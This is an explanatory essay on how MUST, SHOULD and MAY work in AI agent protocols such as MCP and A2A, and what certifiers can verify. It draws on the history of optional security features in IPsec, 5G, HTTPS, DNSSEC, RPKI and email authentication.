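# MUST, SHOULD and MAY in AI agent protocols, and what certifiers can check

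## What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean, and who relies on them

A technical specification describes how products need to behave in order to work together. It usually marks each provision as required, recommended or optional with a small set of keywords, the most common being MUST, SHOULD and MAY. Specifications for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by calling on other software, follow the same custom. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. In the July 2026 version, its page on access control, *Authorization*, includes the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" near the top.

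People in different jobs bring different questions to that sentence. A developer wants to know whether a product may ship without an access check, and what else becomes compulsory if it has one. A tester wants to know whether to fail a server that answers anyone who calls it, and on this wording the answer is no. A certifier, who vouches to third parties that a product meets stated requirements, has a harder task. A server that checks access and one that is open to anyone can both conform, so a buyer could not tell from a certificate reading "conforms to MCP" which of the two is on offer. A regulator asks whether a company that followed the specification has also done what the law demands. After something has gone wrong, a court asks whether it was reasonable for this company to leave the check out, given what it knew and what the server could reach. The word OPTIONAL settles only the tester's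 question and the developer's first question.

### What the agent protocols do

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for how systems format and exchange data. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI, Google and others. Before MCP, each pairing of agent and tool might need its own connecting code; MCP provides one message format for all of them. In MCP, a server is a small program that offers tools to agents. A tool is a single operation that an agent can request, such as a database search. A client is the part of an AI application that sends the requests. In an example from the maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026),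 a client sends a server a request to run a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

That exchange takes more steps when the server requires authorization. The client first sends its request without a token (a piece of data that proves permission), and the server rejects it with the web's standard "unauthorized" code and a pointer to further information. The client follows the pointer to an authorization server, which asks the user for approval if necessary and issues a token. The client then repeats the request with the token attached, and includes the token in every later request. A server without authorization runs the search on the first request.

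Most developers handle these messages with a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that implements the protocol. MCP's maintainers put downloads of the main SDKs at close to half a billion a month in July 2026; Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads don't measure the number of developers, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, which may be a better guide to what is running.

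The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) instead connects agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 it moved to the foundation that already hosted MCP. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand it tasks. The agent that sends the request is the client, and the one that does the work is the server, or remote agent. Both protocols have the same commercial appeal. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), businesses hope to stop building a custom connection for every combination of products.

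Nobody has to adopt either protocol. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers are free to deviate from the published text, and that such protocols succeed because each new user makes them more useful to the rest, not because anyone mandates them. So even a MUST in MCP binds only developers who want to say truthfully that their product conforms to MCP.

### The definitions of 1997

The previous revision of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) takes the meanings of its keywords from RFC 2119, a document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF looks after most of the internet's protocols and publishes its documents as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). RFC 2119, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), defines MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL as "an absolute requirement of the specification" and MUST NOT as "an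 absolute prohibition".

SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, is stronger in RFC 2119 than in everyday use. RFC 2119 allows that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances" for leaving the item out, but "the full implications must be understood and carefully weighed" first. A developer who drops a recommended feature stays within the definition only if they thought the decision through. The product itself doesn't show whether they did, and RFC 2119 doesn't require them to write down their reasons.

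MAY, or OPTIONAL, means that an item is "truly optional". One vendor can include it because customers want it, and another can leave it out. Readers tend to miss that MAY also imposes requirements. A product without the option MUST be prepared to work with one that has it, "though perhaps with reduced functionality", and a product with the option MUST be prepared to work with one that lacks it, except for the feature the option provides.

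That duty is an awkward fit for security features. If the option is a compressed file format, both sides can fall back to the uncompressed one. But an access check is meant to turn some callers away, so "reduced functionality" for a client without a token means being refused. The duty also applies in the other direction, so a client that supports authorization still has to deal with servers that have none.

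MCP's own text has a small example of this, with SHOULD in place of MAY. When an authorization server sends its approval back to the client, it SHOULD include its own identifier, so that an attacker cannot trick the client into handing the approval code to the wrong server. The client MUST compare any identifier it receives with the one it expected. But because the server can omit the identifier, the client is instructed to proceed without one if the server hasn't announced that it supports the feature.

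RFC 2119 also limits the use of the keywords. Writers must use them "with care and sparingly", and only where interoperation actually requires it or "to limit behavior which has potential for causing harm". The RFC's example of harm is modest (programs that resend their messages too often), but the wording is general and does not exclude harm to users. Writers must not use the keywords to impose a particular method that interoperation does not need. Under these rules, an agent protocol could require a check on who is calling because open servers can do damage. To require one particular technique for the check, its writers would also have to show that clients and servers cannot otherwise understand each other, which can often be argued for a login procedure.

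In the document's last substantive section, a short one on security, Bradner warns that the effects of not implementing a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle". He says specification writers should explain the security implications of departing from either, because "most implementors will not have had the benefit of the experience and discussion" behind the text. Bradner (1996), a draft under the same title from the previous August, contained only a general call for careful consideration. The added advice bears directly on SHOULD, because developers can hardly weigh the implications of departing from it if nobody has explained them.

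Bradner notes in RFC 2119 that the keywords' force depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. MCP's authorization page works in a similar way on a smaller scale. It contains dozens of MUSTs, including that a server MUST check that a token was issued for that server and no other. But the page first makes authorization OPTIONAL, and its instructions to follow the rules apply only "when supported". The MUSTs are therefore conditional requirements, which bind only developers who have chosen authorization. The summary in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) omits this condition and states that implementations using HTTP, the web's transport protocol, SHOULD conform to the authorization rules. A developer who reads only the summary will think authorization over HTTP is recommended, when the full page makes it optional.

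### Capital letters and binding text

RFC 2119 described its keywords as "often capitalized", which left readers unsure whether a lowercase "must" had the defined meaning. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, clarified that the words have their defined meanings only in capitals and their normal English meanings in lowercase. The two RFCs together form BCP 14 (Best Current Practice 14), and the MCP specification cites both. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* refers only to RFC 2119, so it is less clear how to read a lowercase "should" in A2A.

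The *Overview* uses MUST NOT to forbid a server to rely on earlier requests over the same connection. A boxed note a few lines down uses lower case: a server "must not treat connection or process identity as a proxy" for a continuing conversation. Under RFC 8174, only the upper-case form has the defined force. OASIS, an industry consortium that publishes standards, makes the same distinction in its keyword guidelines, where a lower-case "must" only states an aim and an upper-case "MUST" states what a product has to do to conform.

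Leiba adds that a lot of binding text uses no keywords at all. Binding text is usually called *normative*, while text that only helps the reader to understand is called *informative*. The IETF's steering group, in IESG (2025), gives the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", a plain statement about line endings that every client has to follow. The MCP specification names a file of machine-readable type definitions as the "source of truth" for all its messages, and A2A likewise treats a definition file as the normative source. Anyone who only counts MUSTs will miss the requirements in these files. One MCP code sample, by contrast, is labeled "non-normative", so a product that differs from it breaks no rule.

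The steering group issued its statement because use of the keywords had become "less crisp". For SHOULD in particular, it says authors ought to explain the reason for a recommendation and the consequences of ignoring it. They ought not to use SHOULD merely to avoid committing to MUST or to express a preference. The group does accept SHOULD as a way to accommodate older products during a change, if the authors state that reason explicitly. The rule on server identifiers is one of the better uses of SHOULD in MCP by this standard, because its authors say they expect to raise it to MUST in a future revision and encourage developers to prepare.

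### The verbs of formal standards

Certifiers more often work with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which use a different vocabulary. The drafting rules are in ISO/IEC (2021), an edition that the JISC/JSA (2026) procedures still cite.

| Force of the provision | IETF keyword | ISO/IEC verb |
|---|---|---|
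| Required | MUST, SHALL, REQUIRED | shall |
| Recommended | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | should |
| Permitted | MAY, OPTIONAL | may |
| Possible, or within a product's ability | none | can |
| Imposed from outside, for instance by law | none | must |

The bottom row can confuse anyone who moves between the two systems. MUST is the strongest word in an IETF-style specification, but in an ISO or IEC standard "must" refers to a constraint from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or a national law. The ISO and IEC drafting rules forbid using it in place of "shall".

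The middle rows match less closely than they seem to. An ISO/IEC recommendation conveys a choice "deemed to be particularly suitable", without excluding others, but unlike SHOULD in RFC 2119, it doesn't require a reader who chooses differently to weigh the implications first. An ISO/IEC permission conveys consent to do something but, unlike MAY, carries no general duty to work with products whose makers chose otherwise. "Shall" is closest to its counterpart, MUST, because it marks criteria that a product has to meet without deviation before anyone can claim that it conforms, but ISO and IEC also require those criteria to be objectively verifiable, which RFC 2119 does not. Both traditions call for discipline in setting requirements. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in KANBrief, a German newsletter on safety standards, urge committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary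 and to consider dropping it if it is not.

ISO and IEC also distinguish binding from explanatory text more formally than the IETF does. A normative element describes the scope of a document or sets out its provisions, while an informative element helps people understand or use the document. A recommendation is a provision, so it is normative even though a product can ignore it and still conform.

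### From conformance to liability

A product conforms to a specification when it meets the requirements that apply to it. An MCP server that accepts requests from anyone can conform, because the requirement to check tokens does not apply to it.

Legal compliance means fulfilling duties that the law imposes. A standard "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it", as the ISO/IEC rules state, but a statute or contract that refers to the standard can.

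ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It covers only those requirements, so a certificate of conformance to MCP alone would cover a server open to anyone as well as one that restricts access.

Accreditation is a judgement about the certifier, not the product. Gaia-X's glossary entry *Accreditation*, which reproduces the field's international vocabulary, describes it as a formal demonstration of competence, impartiality and consistent operation. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory.

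Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and usually means having to compensate the person harmed. A certificate does not guarantee anything about liability. The same vocabulary, in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, includes a warning that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

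## Required to build, switched on by default, required to use

The sentence "encryption is mandatory in this protocol" can mean that makers must build encryption into their products, that it must be switched on by default, or that all communication must use it. A buyer who assumes all communication must be encrypted, when the protocol only requires products to include encryption, may end up with none even though the supplier has followed the rules.

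A feature is *mandatory to implement* when makers must include it in working order in every conforming product, whether or not anyone switches it on. A feature is *on by default* when the product arrives with it switched on and it stays on unless someone switches it off. A specification can require this default or leave it to the maker. A feature is *mandatory to use* when the protocol does not operate without it, as with the encryption built into QUIC, a newer transport protocol for the web.

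If a feature is required to use, every product must include it, or the products could not communicate. The reverse is not true, because a product can include a feature that its owner never switches on. Whether a feature is required to build also doesn't determine its default setting. A maker may ship a required feature switched off or an optional one switched on.

### What the IETF required in 2002

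The IETF chose to make security mandatory to implement but not mandatory to use. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002; RFC 3365) records this policy. Its section "MUST is for Implementors" separates "MUST implement" from "MUST use" and requires only that implementers provide security. The abstract, read alone, suggests that use is also compulsory, because it says that IETF protocols MUST make use of strong security mechanisms.

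The policy goes back to an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995. The question was whether internet standards should support "export" grade security, meaning encryption weak enough to satisfy export controls. The overwhelming view was that the IETF should standardise the best security available, regardless of national policies. Over time the IETF read that decision more broadly, to mean that all its protocols should operate securely.

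Schiller mainly argues that designers cannot foresee where people will use a protocol. Some designers objected that their protocols were only for protected networks, where security would not be an issue. Schiller answers that such protocols end up on the open internet anyway, and that by the time anyone notices, it is too late to fix them. Schiller also points out that many of the large attacks of 2000 began with attackers taking over other people's computers, so an insecure protocol can hurt people who never chose it.

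Some closed networks are safe, and security processing can slow a system down significantly, so Schiller finds it "completely reasonable" to let users disable security. This is consistent with the first argument, because a designer has to decide once for every future user, while someone who runs a network knows where it is today. They can switch the feature on when that changes, provided that the product includes it.

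Schiller leaves open whether security is on by default, writing in one paragraph of users who "disable" it and in the next of users "enabling" it. The "end user" makes this choice, but Schiller calls that a fuzzy notion that covers any deployer of the technology, up to an entire enterprise. The people whose data is at risk may therefore have no say. A specification that makes "security" mandatory to implement also has to name the kind of protection it means. In a building's heating system, for example, Schiller sees little need to keep the messages to the vents secret, but a likely need to verify who sent them and that nobody altered them.

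### IPsec in IPv6

IPsec is a set of protocols that protects individual packets sent between two machines, so programs can benefit without their own security code. IPv6 is the newer version of the internet's basic addressing protocol. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Loughney, 2006, RFC 4294) made support for IPsec a MUST for every IPv6 node, meaning any device that uses IPv6.

The same document only recommended automatic key management. Two devices can use IPsec only if they hold matching keys, and entering keys by hand is rarely practical beyond a few machines. So a device could satisfy the MUST and still have no workable way to set up a protected connection with a machine it had never connected to before.

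In December 2011, the replacement, *IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 6434), lowered IPsec to a SHOULD. Jankiewicz (2011) explains that other security technologies had spread, such as TLS for web traffic and SSH for remote logins, that none suited every need, and that IPsec was unlikely to displace the rest. Some devices run only one or two applications, for which a simpler method may be enough, and some sensors have hardware too limited for full IPsec. Jankiewicz also warns that security in practice depends on keys, certificates and operating procedures, and that one weak component can undo much of the benefit of the others.

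The IETF's steering group later asked for something close to this, an explanation of the reason for any SHOULD. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 8504; Chown, 2019) kept the SHOULD, as did a draft revision of July 2026 (Chown, 2026). The change from MUST to SHOULD was also smaller than the two words suggest, because Loughney's MUST was in an Informational document, while the 2019 SHOULD is in a Best Current Practice, which carries more weight in the IETF.

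Evidence about whether IPv6 devices included IPsec is thin and contradictory. Some engineers who followed the change believed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec throughout the years when it was a MUST. In October 2015, Beckman insisted on a mailing list for network operators that a product without IPsec was "not really IPv6". When another subscriber pointed to the 2011 change, Beckman replied that the vast majority of IPv6-capable nodes had IPsec anyway. Neither side offered a count. Even if Beckman was right, a device can include IPsec without using it, so we can't infer from the claim how much IPv6 traffic IPsec protects.

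Chown's documents also show the effect of a default. Most common platforms now support IPv6 and have it switched on by default, so IPv6 security is an issue even on networks that supposedly run only IPv4 and whose managers never chose IPv6.

### Protections that mobile operators may leave off

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, sets separate requirements for equipment and for the operators who run it. *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the rules for 5G. Equipment must support encryption and integrity protection (which reveals tampering) for the control messages that a phone and the network use to manage their connection, and for user data such as web pages and video. Operators must use integrity protection for control messages, but they may leave off encryption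 of those messages and both protections for user data.

An operator leaves encryption off by selecting a "null" algorithm. The phone and the network still go through the usual steps of agreeing on an algorithm, but this one doesn't encrypt anything. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) notes that the data then travels as plain text.

4G had no integrity protection for user data, which Nie and colleagues attribute to its perceived burden on devices. 5G requires every phone and base station to support it but lets operators choose not to use it. The burden may have been overstated. In *BigMac*, Heijligenberg, Knips and colleagues (2023) measured how the protection affects performance, to correct misconceptions about its effect on users.

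4G phones sent a subscriber's permanent identifier unencrypted when the network requested it, so an attacker with a fake base station could request it and track the owner. A 5G phone can encrypt the identifier with a key from its operator. Under the 3GPP rules, it may send the identifier in the clear only in certain emergency calls, or if the operator has chosen the null method or has not supplied a key. Because of the last exception, the identifier is not concealed by default, even if the phone is capable of it. The US standards agency NIST therefore tells operators that they have to enable the feature both in the network and on SIM cards, and select a cipher other than the null one.

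Researchers have checked what a few operators did. Nie and colleagues connected one model of phone to the networks of three Chinese operators in Beijing and recorded the control messages over three days. Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks*, did much the same on three private 5G networks run by one large operator in a Spanish city. All six were "standalone" networks, which have a 5G core as well as 5G radio.

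| Protection | Must operators use it? | Nie and colleagues, 3 operators | Eleftherakis and colleagues, 3 networks of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of control messages | Yes | 3 of 3 | Lapses in 3 of 3 |
| New temporary identifier after the network contacts an idle phone | Yes | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Concealment of the permanent identifier | No | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Encryption of radio control messages | No | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
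| Encryption of user data | No | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
| Integrity of user data | No | 0 of 3 | Not reported |

The networks differed in which optional protections they switched on. The Chinese operators encrypted radio control messages but exposed the permanent identifier, and the Spanish networks did the opposite. Two of the Chinese operators left another class of control messages unencrypted, a set-up Nie and colleagues call "compliant but unsafe".

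The compulsory protections were not always switched on either. All three Spanish networks left out the integrity code from the message that specifies which security methods a phone should use. 5G networks must also give a phone a new temporary identifier at set moments, so that nobody can track it by the old one. None of the Chinese operators did so after contacting an idle phone, and one of the Spanish networks kept the same identifier for two days. The other two Spanish networks did issue new identifiers, but sent them without encryption, which is optional, or integrity protection, which is compulsory.

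The phones stayed connected anyway. A rule that operators must use a feature is therefore weaker than a protocol that cannot run without it, and only in the second case is the feature mandatory to use in the sense defined above. Nie and colleagues recommend that 3GPP make user-data integrity and identifier concealment mandatory to use. But their results on temporary identifiers suggest that stronger wording in the specification would not be enough unless phones also refused to connect without the protection, or someone checked that operators used it.

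A third set of measurements shows how easily one can mistake a missing feature for an unused one. In *European 5G Security in the Wild*, Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2023) tested two operators across six Spanish cities and found no concealment of permanent identifiers. But every network they encountered was "non-standalone", with 5G radio attached to a 4G core, so the operators had no concealment to switch on. Both operators encrypted user data almost everywhere, although the standard made this optional. The exception was one operator in Tarragona, where the researchers found no 5G channel for user data.

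These samples are far too small to give a worldwide rate, and the Spanish private networks carried little traffic and no ordinary calls. Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026), in *5G-Shark*, conclude from recent studies, not from a new count, that identifier concealment appears largely absent in current networks. The three networks that Eleftherakis and colleagues tested are exceptions.

### Requirements that depend on a choice

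Conditional requirements, such as MCP's rules on authorization, have the form "if a product does A, it MUST do B", where A is a feature or setting that someone has chosen. A product that doesn't do A meets the requirement whether or not it does B. Another example, found in both Jankiewicz and Chown, is that nodes that implement IPsec MUST implement ESP, the component that can encrypt packets.

Oddly, a maker that includes IPsec without ESP breaks a MUST, while a maker that leaves out IPsec altogether departs only from a SHOULD, so its product may still pass. This makes some sense, because a device that appears to support IPsec but lacks its main component could mislead the devices that connect to it. But counting the MUSTs in a specification will overstate how much protection a conforming product must provide.

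A conditional requirement achieves less when makers can easily avoid the condition. Jankiewicz requires nodes that need to join multicast groups (sets of machines that receive the same packets) to support a protocol for managing membership. On most types of network, IPv6 devices have to join such groups to find their neighbours, so the condition exempts hardly any of them. Makers can avoid supporting IPsec much more easily.

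It also matters who controls the condition. For IPsec, the maker controls it and is also the party bound by the MUST. A 5G phone has to conceal its owner's permanent identifier only if the operator has supplied a key, so a phone that broadcasts the identifier may be following the specification exactly.

The conditional requirement can therefore be combined with any of the other three kinds of "mandatory", rather than ranking as stronger or weaker than them. B, which is required when the condition is met, may be something to build, to ship switched on, or to use.

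### Required, shipped, switched off and documented

Suppose a specification requires every server to implement an access check. A vendor builds the check correctly but ships the server with it switched off, and explains on the first page of the installation guide how to switch it on. A customer installs the server and never switches the check on. A stranger then connects and deletes the customer's files.

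The check was mandatory to implement, off by default and not mandatory to use. These terms don't cover the guide, which is also important. Schiller wanted security in every product so that users would have the option of enabling it, and users can hardly enable a feature they don't know about. Without the guide, the vendor would have met the requirement without achieving its purpose.

The developer and the tester would both call the check mandatory. The developer had to include it for the product to conform, and the tester has to follow the guide, switch it on and see whether it rejects unknown callers. A tester who tried the server only as shipped would find that it accepts anyone and might wrongly fail it.

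The certifier's answer depends on what the certificate covers. The check is mandatory for the product, so the vendor has earned the certificate, but it is not mandatory for the customer's running service because the specification doesn't require the customer to switch it on. An accurate product certificate could therefore still mislead the customer's own clients unless it stated which settings the certifier had examined.

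A court would probably not call the check mandatory for the customer, and might not care much whether the word "mandatory" applied. It could take the MUST as a sign that the people who wrote the specification thought the check was important. It would then ask why the vendor shipped the product with the check switched off and why the customer left it off. The vendor would point to the guide, and the customer would point to the default setting.

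## Whether optional security features went unused on the internet

One argument for making more controls mandatory in agent protocols is that people don't use optional ones. Several decades of internet history provide evidence on this claim, but it is too vague to test as stated.

"Unused" can mean that makers don't build a feature, that operators don't turn it on, or that most traffic doesn't use it. In February 2017, about one in ten of a million websites sent visitors to an encrypted page by default. Yet more than half of browsing on desktop computers was encrypted, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. The feature's age also matters, since 40% use would be impressive after two years but poor after twenty. Low use is evidence against making a feature OPTIONAL only if a MUST would have led to more use.

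The claim that optional security features went unused can be tested as two narrower claims. The first is that, ten years after the IETF standardises an optional protection, most operators who could switch it on have not done so, which can be settled by counting. The second is that more of them would have switched it on if the specification had required it. The evidence for this is much thinner because it concerns something that never happened.

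### HTTPS from 2000 to 2026

HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read or alter a page. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. It also requires the website to present a certificate, issued by a certificate authority, confirming that the site controls the name in the address bar. The IETF published the HTTPS specification in 2000, but website owners did not have to adopt it.

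For the next fifteen years, most websites did not use HTTPS. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the sites that did were mainly those that took payments, because the card industry required it. Certificates cost money, and even experts could fail to set one up.

Two papers measure the change that followed. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a decade of usage statistics from Google's Chrome browser. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) gives a broader snapshot from early 2017, combining statistics from Chrome (billions of page loads) and Firefox (the 0.7% of ordinary users who had agreed to share data) with scans of web servers. In the table, a site "offers" HTTPS if HTTPS works when a visitor requests it, and uses it "by default" if the site redirects all visitors to HTTPS.

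| Date | What the researchers counted | Share using HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page visits in Chrome | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| April 2016 | About a million websites | 30% offer it, 5% by default | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | About a million websites | 40% offer it, 10% by default | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | 100 top sites, excluding Google's | 54% offer it, 44% by default | Felt and colleagues |
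| February 2017 | 101 million internet hosts of all kinds | 10% offer it | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | US page loads in Chrome on Windows | 63% | Felt and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Page visits in Chrome | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Visits to public sites in Chrome | Nearly 97% on Linux, over 99% on Android and Mac | Thompson and colleagues |

A test of whether optional security features go unused would have found this true of HTTPS in 2015 but false in 2020 if the later test counted page visits. The specification let website owners choose whether to use HTTPS throughout this period.

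Even the browser figures depend on how one counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which is encrypted, and visit the same nine unencrypted results. The first person opens each result in a new tab, so HTTPS accounts for 10% of page loads. The second returns to Google's results page between visits, which raises the HTTPS share to about 50%.

HTTPS use also varied by country. In Chrome on Windows, 63% of page loads in the United States used HTTPS, compared with 29% in South Korea. The most popular sites in South Korea offered HTTPS almost as often as those in the United States (75% against 81%), and Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap in use. The same specification applied in both countries, so its wording can't explain the gap either.

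### Certificates, browsers and governments

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates automatically, opened to the public at the end of 2015. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, a thesis on its first year, Aertsen (2016) attributes the earlier delay in HTTPS adoption to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. Let's Encrypt reduced both the price of certificates and the work involved. By January 2017 it had more than 20 million active certificates. Felt and colleagues credit it, along with website-building services that had added HTTPS, for the growth in HTTPS among smaller sites. Free certificates made HTTPS more widely available, but only 10% of the million sites had made it the default by then.

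Browser makers first encouraged sites to adopt HTTPS by restricting some new web features to HTTPS pages, which Felt and colleagues think helped persuade the large sites. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page, and Chrome later labelled all unencrypted pages "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook this label and that it appears only after the browser has made the insecure connection. Since October 2026 Chrome has by default asked users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS.

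Google had offered that setting as an opt-in since 2022. Thompson and colleagues say that stronger measures against the remaining HTTP traffic were possible only because HTTPS use was already high. Otherwise, frequent warnings would have disrupted browsing. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The strictest measure therefore came last, when few sites still had to change.

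A White House memorandum required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving HTTPS* (2017) reports that support rose from a clear minority of executive-branch .gov domains to a clear majority after the policy, and that the government overtook the private sector. 18F was a federal technology team, so it was assessing its own government's policy. Private sites were also adopting HTTPS quickly in those years, so the fact that the government overtook them suggests that the memorandum had an effect of its own. It covered too few sites to explain much of the worldwide rise in HTTPS.

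Nobody has cleanly separated these influences, which overlapped in time, but the dates rule out some simple explanations. On one link into a Japanese network, HTTPS doubled from about 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to about 40% in January 2017, and Let's Encrypt was not yet open for most of that period. Many large sites had switched to HTTPS after reports of widespread surveillance and tampering. Among the 100 top sites, default HTTPS rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017, mostly before the password warnings took effect, though some owners may have been preparing for them. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) point out that most page visits had HTTPS protection while only a minority of popular sites supported it, so decisions by a few companies could change the figures substantially.

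Much of the remaining unencrypted browsing goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificate authorities can't vouch for these addresses, because nobody owns them and millions of households use the same ones. Thompson and colleagues found that, for many of the organisations behind the other HTTP visits, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard and "simply has not received attention". This is the best evidence from HTTPS that some operators leave a protection off for no particular reason. A MUST or a default would be most likely to change what these operators do.

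### Encryption in HTTP/2 and QUIC

HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, came out in 2015. Its designers debated whether to require encryption but could not agree, so the specification makes encryption optional. Implementations that do encrypt must meet certain requirements, such as using a minimum version of the encryption protocol.

The HTTP/2 specification allowed unencrypted connections, but the makers of the main browsers supported the protocol only over encrypted ones. Website owners who wanted the extra speed therefore had to get a certificate. *Who's Breaking the Rules?* (Rautenstrauch and Stock, 2024) cites a figure of up to 66% of websites using HTTP/2. Unencrypted HTTP/2 is still used mostly between servers inside companies' own networks, where no browser is involved.

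Browser makers can still force websites to make security changes. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, sets 15 March 2027 as the date when Chrome will stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google gave website owners a little over three months' public notice and did not have to wait for the IETF to change a keyword in a standard.

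QUIC, which carries the newest version of HTTP, goes further by making encryption mandatory to use. The steps that open a connection also set up its encryption keys, so every QUIC connection is encrypted, and the only meaningful measure of uptake is the share of traffic that uses QUIC.

QUIC's designers could require encryption more easily than most protocol designers can. No older, unencrypted products used the IETF's version of the protocol, and a browser that couldn't connect over QUIC could go back to the older transport. QUIC encrypts the connection and lets the client check the server's identity, but it doesn't require the client to prove its own, so an agent server that accepts requests from anyone could still do so over QUIC.

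### Domain names, routes and email

The domain name system is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. DNSSEC adds signatures to its entries so that computers can detect forged answers. It protects a lookup only if the owner of the name, or the company that manages it, has signed the entries and the operator of the lookup server checks the signatures. The IETF published DNSSEC in its present form in 2005. About two decades later, Bucknall and colleagues used a public tracker to put adoption below 10 percent.

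The registries that run .nl (the Netherlands) and .se (Sweden) gave registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a small discount for each name correctly signed with DNSSEC. By 2017 about half the names in each domain were signed, against roughly one in a hundred in .com. The same specification applied to all three domains, so the difference can't come from its keywords. It may not come entirely from the discount either, because both registries also promoted DNSSEC in other ways. Most owners probably never decided whether to sign, since a registrar that manages its customers' entries can sign them all at once.

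Any network can announce that it is the destination for a block of addresses, and neighbours that don't check the claim may send it traffic meant for someone else. RPKI lets the holder of the addresses publish a signed record naming the network allowed to announce them. Other networks can then discard announcements that conflict with the record, which is called route origin validation.

Bucknall and colleagues say that RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, but do not say whether they mean signed records or validation, so the figure can't be taken as the share of networks that validate. Signed records are public and anyone can count them, but to learn whether a network discards false announcements, researchers usually have to make one using their own addresses and see how far it travels.

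The original email protocols let anyone put any sender's name on a message. Three optional additions address this. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail, DKIM lets the sending server sign each message, and DMARC lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with a message if neither check confirms the domain in the visible "From" line. All three had been available for years when Google and Yahoo announced that they would require them of bulk senders from February 2024. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses.

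Google reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65% during 2024. It counted messages rather than domains, so a few very large senders, or spammers who gave up, could account for much of the fall. The rule also accepted the weakest DMARC policy, "none", with which a domain owner asks receivers to take no action when a message fails the DMARC check. A company could therefore meet the requirement without asking receivers to act against mail forged in its name, much as a mobile operator can select the null algorithm.

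### Who pays, who gains and who moves first

In most of these cases, the work mainly benefits someone other than the person who does it. A website owner pays for and installs the certificate, which makes the visitor's password harder to steal, and an owner who left a site unencrypted lost little directly. The email rule gave bulk senders their own reason to authenticate their messages, because those who ignored it risked having their messages rejected.

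Many protections also do little until others adopt them. RPKI, for example, helps only when an address holder has published a record and other networks validate routes against it. HTTPS needs only one website and one browser, which may be a large part of why it spread so much further than DNSSEC.

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) offers some statistical support for this. It studied 155 RFCs that experts had earlier labelled as widely deployed or not. RFCs were more likely to be widely deployed if they needed changes only at the two ends of a connection, and less likely if they might need changes across the whole internet. They also did better if they did not have to displace an existing protocol.

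Many sites run both HTTP and HTTPS because switching off HTTP may lose them visitors who arrive by old links. But an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit, and Thompson and colleagues note that people often make one without noticing, when an HTTP address immediately redirects to the HTTPS version.

Internet upgrades unrelated to security also spread slowly. The IETF standardised IPv6 in 1998, mainly to supply more addresses, but it serves only about half of internet users because it does not work directly with the older version and early adopters bore much of the cost. A security feature may therefore spread slowly partly because it is an upgrade to something that already works.

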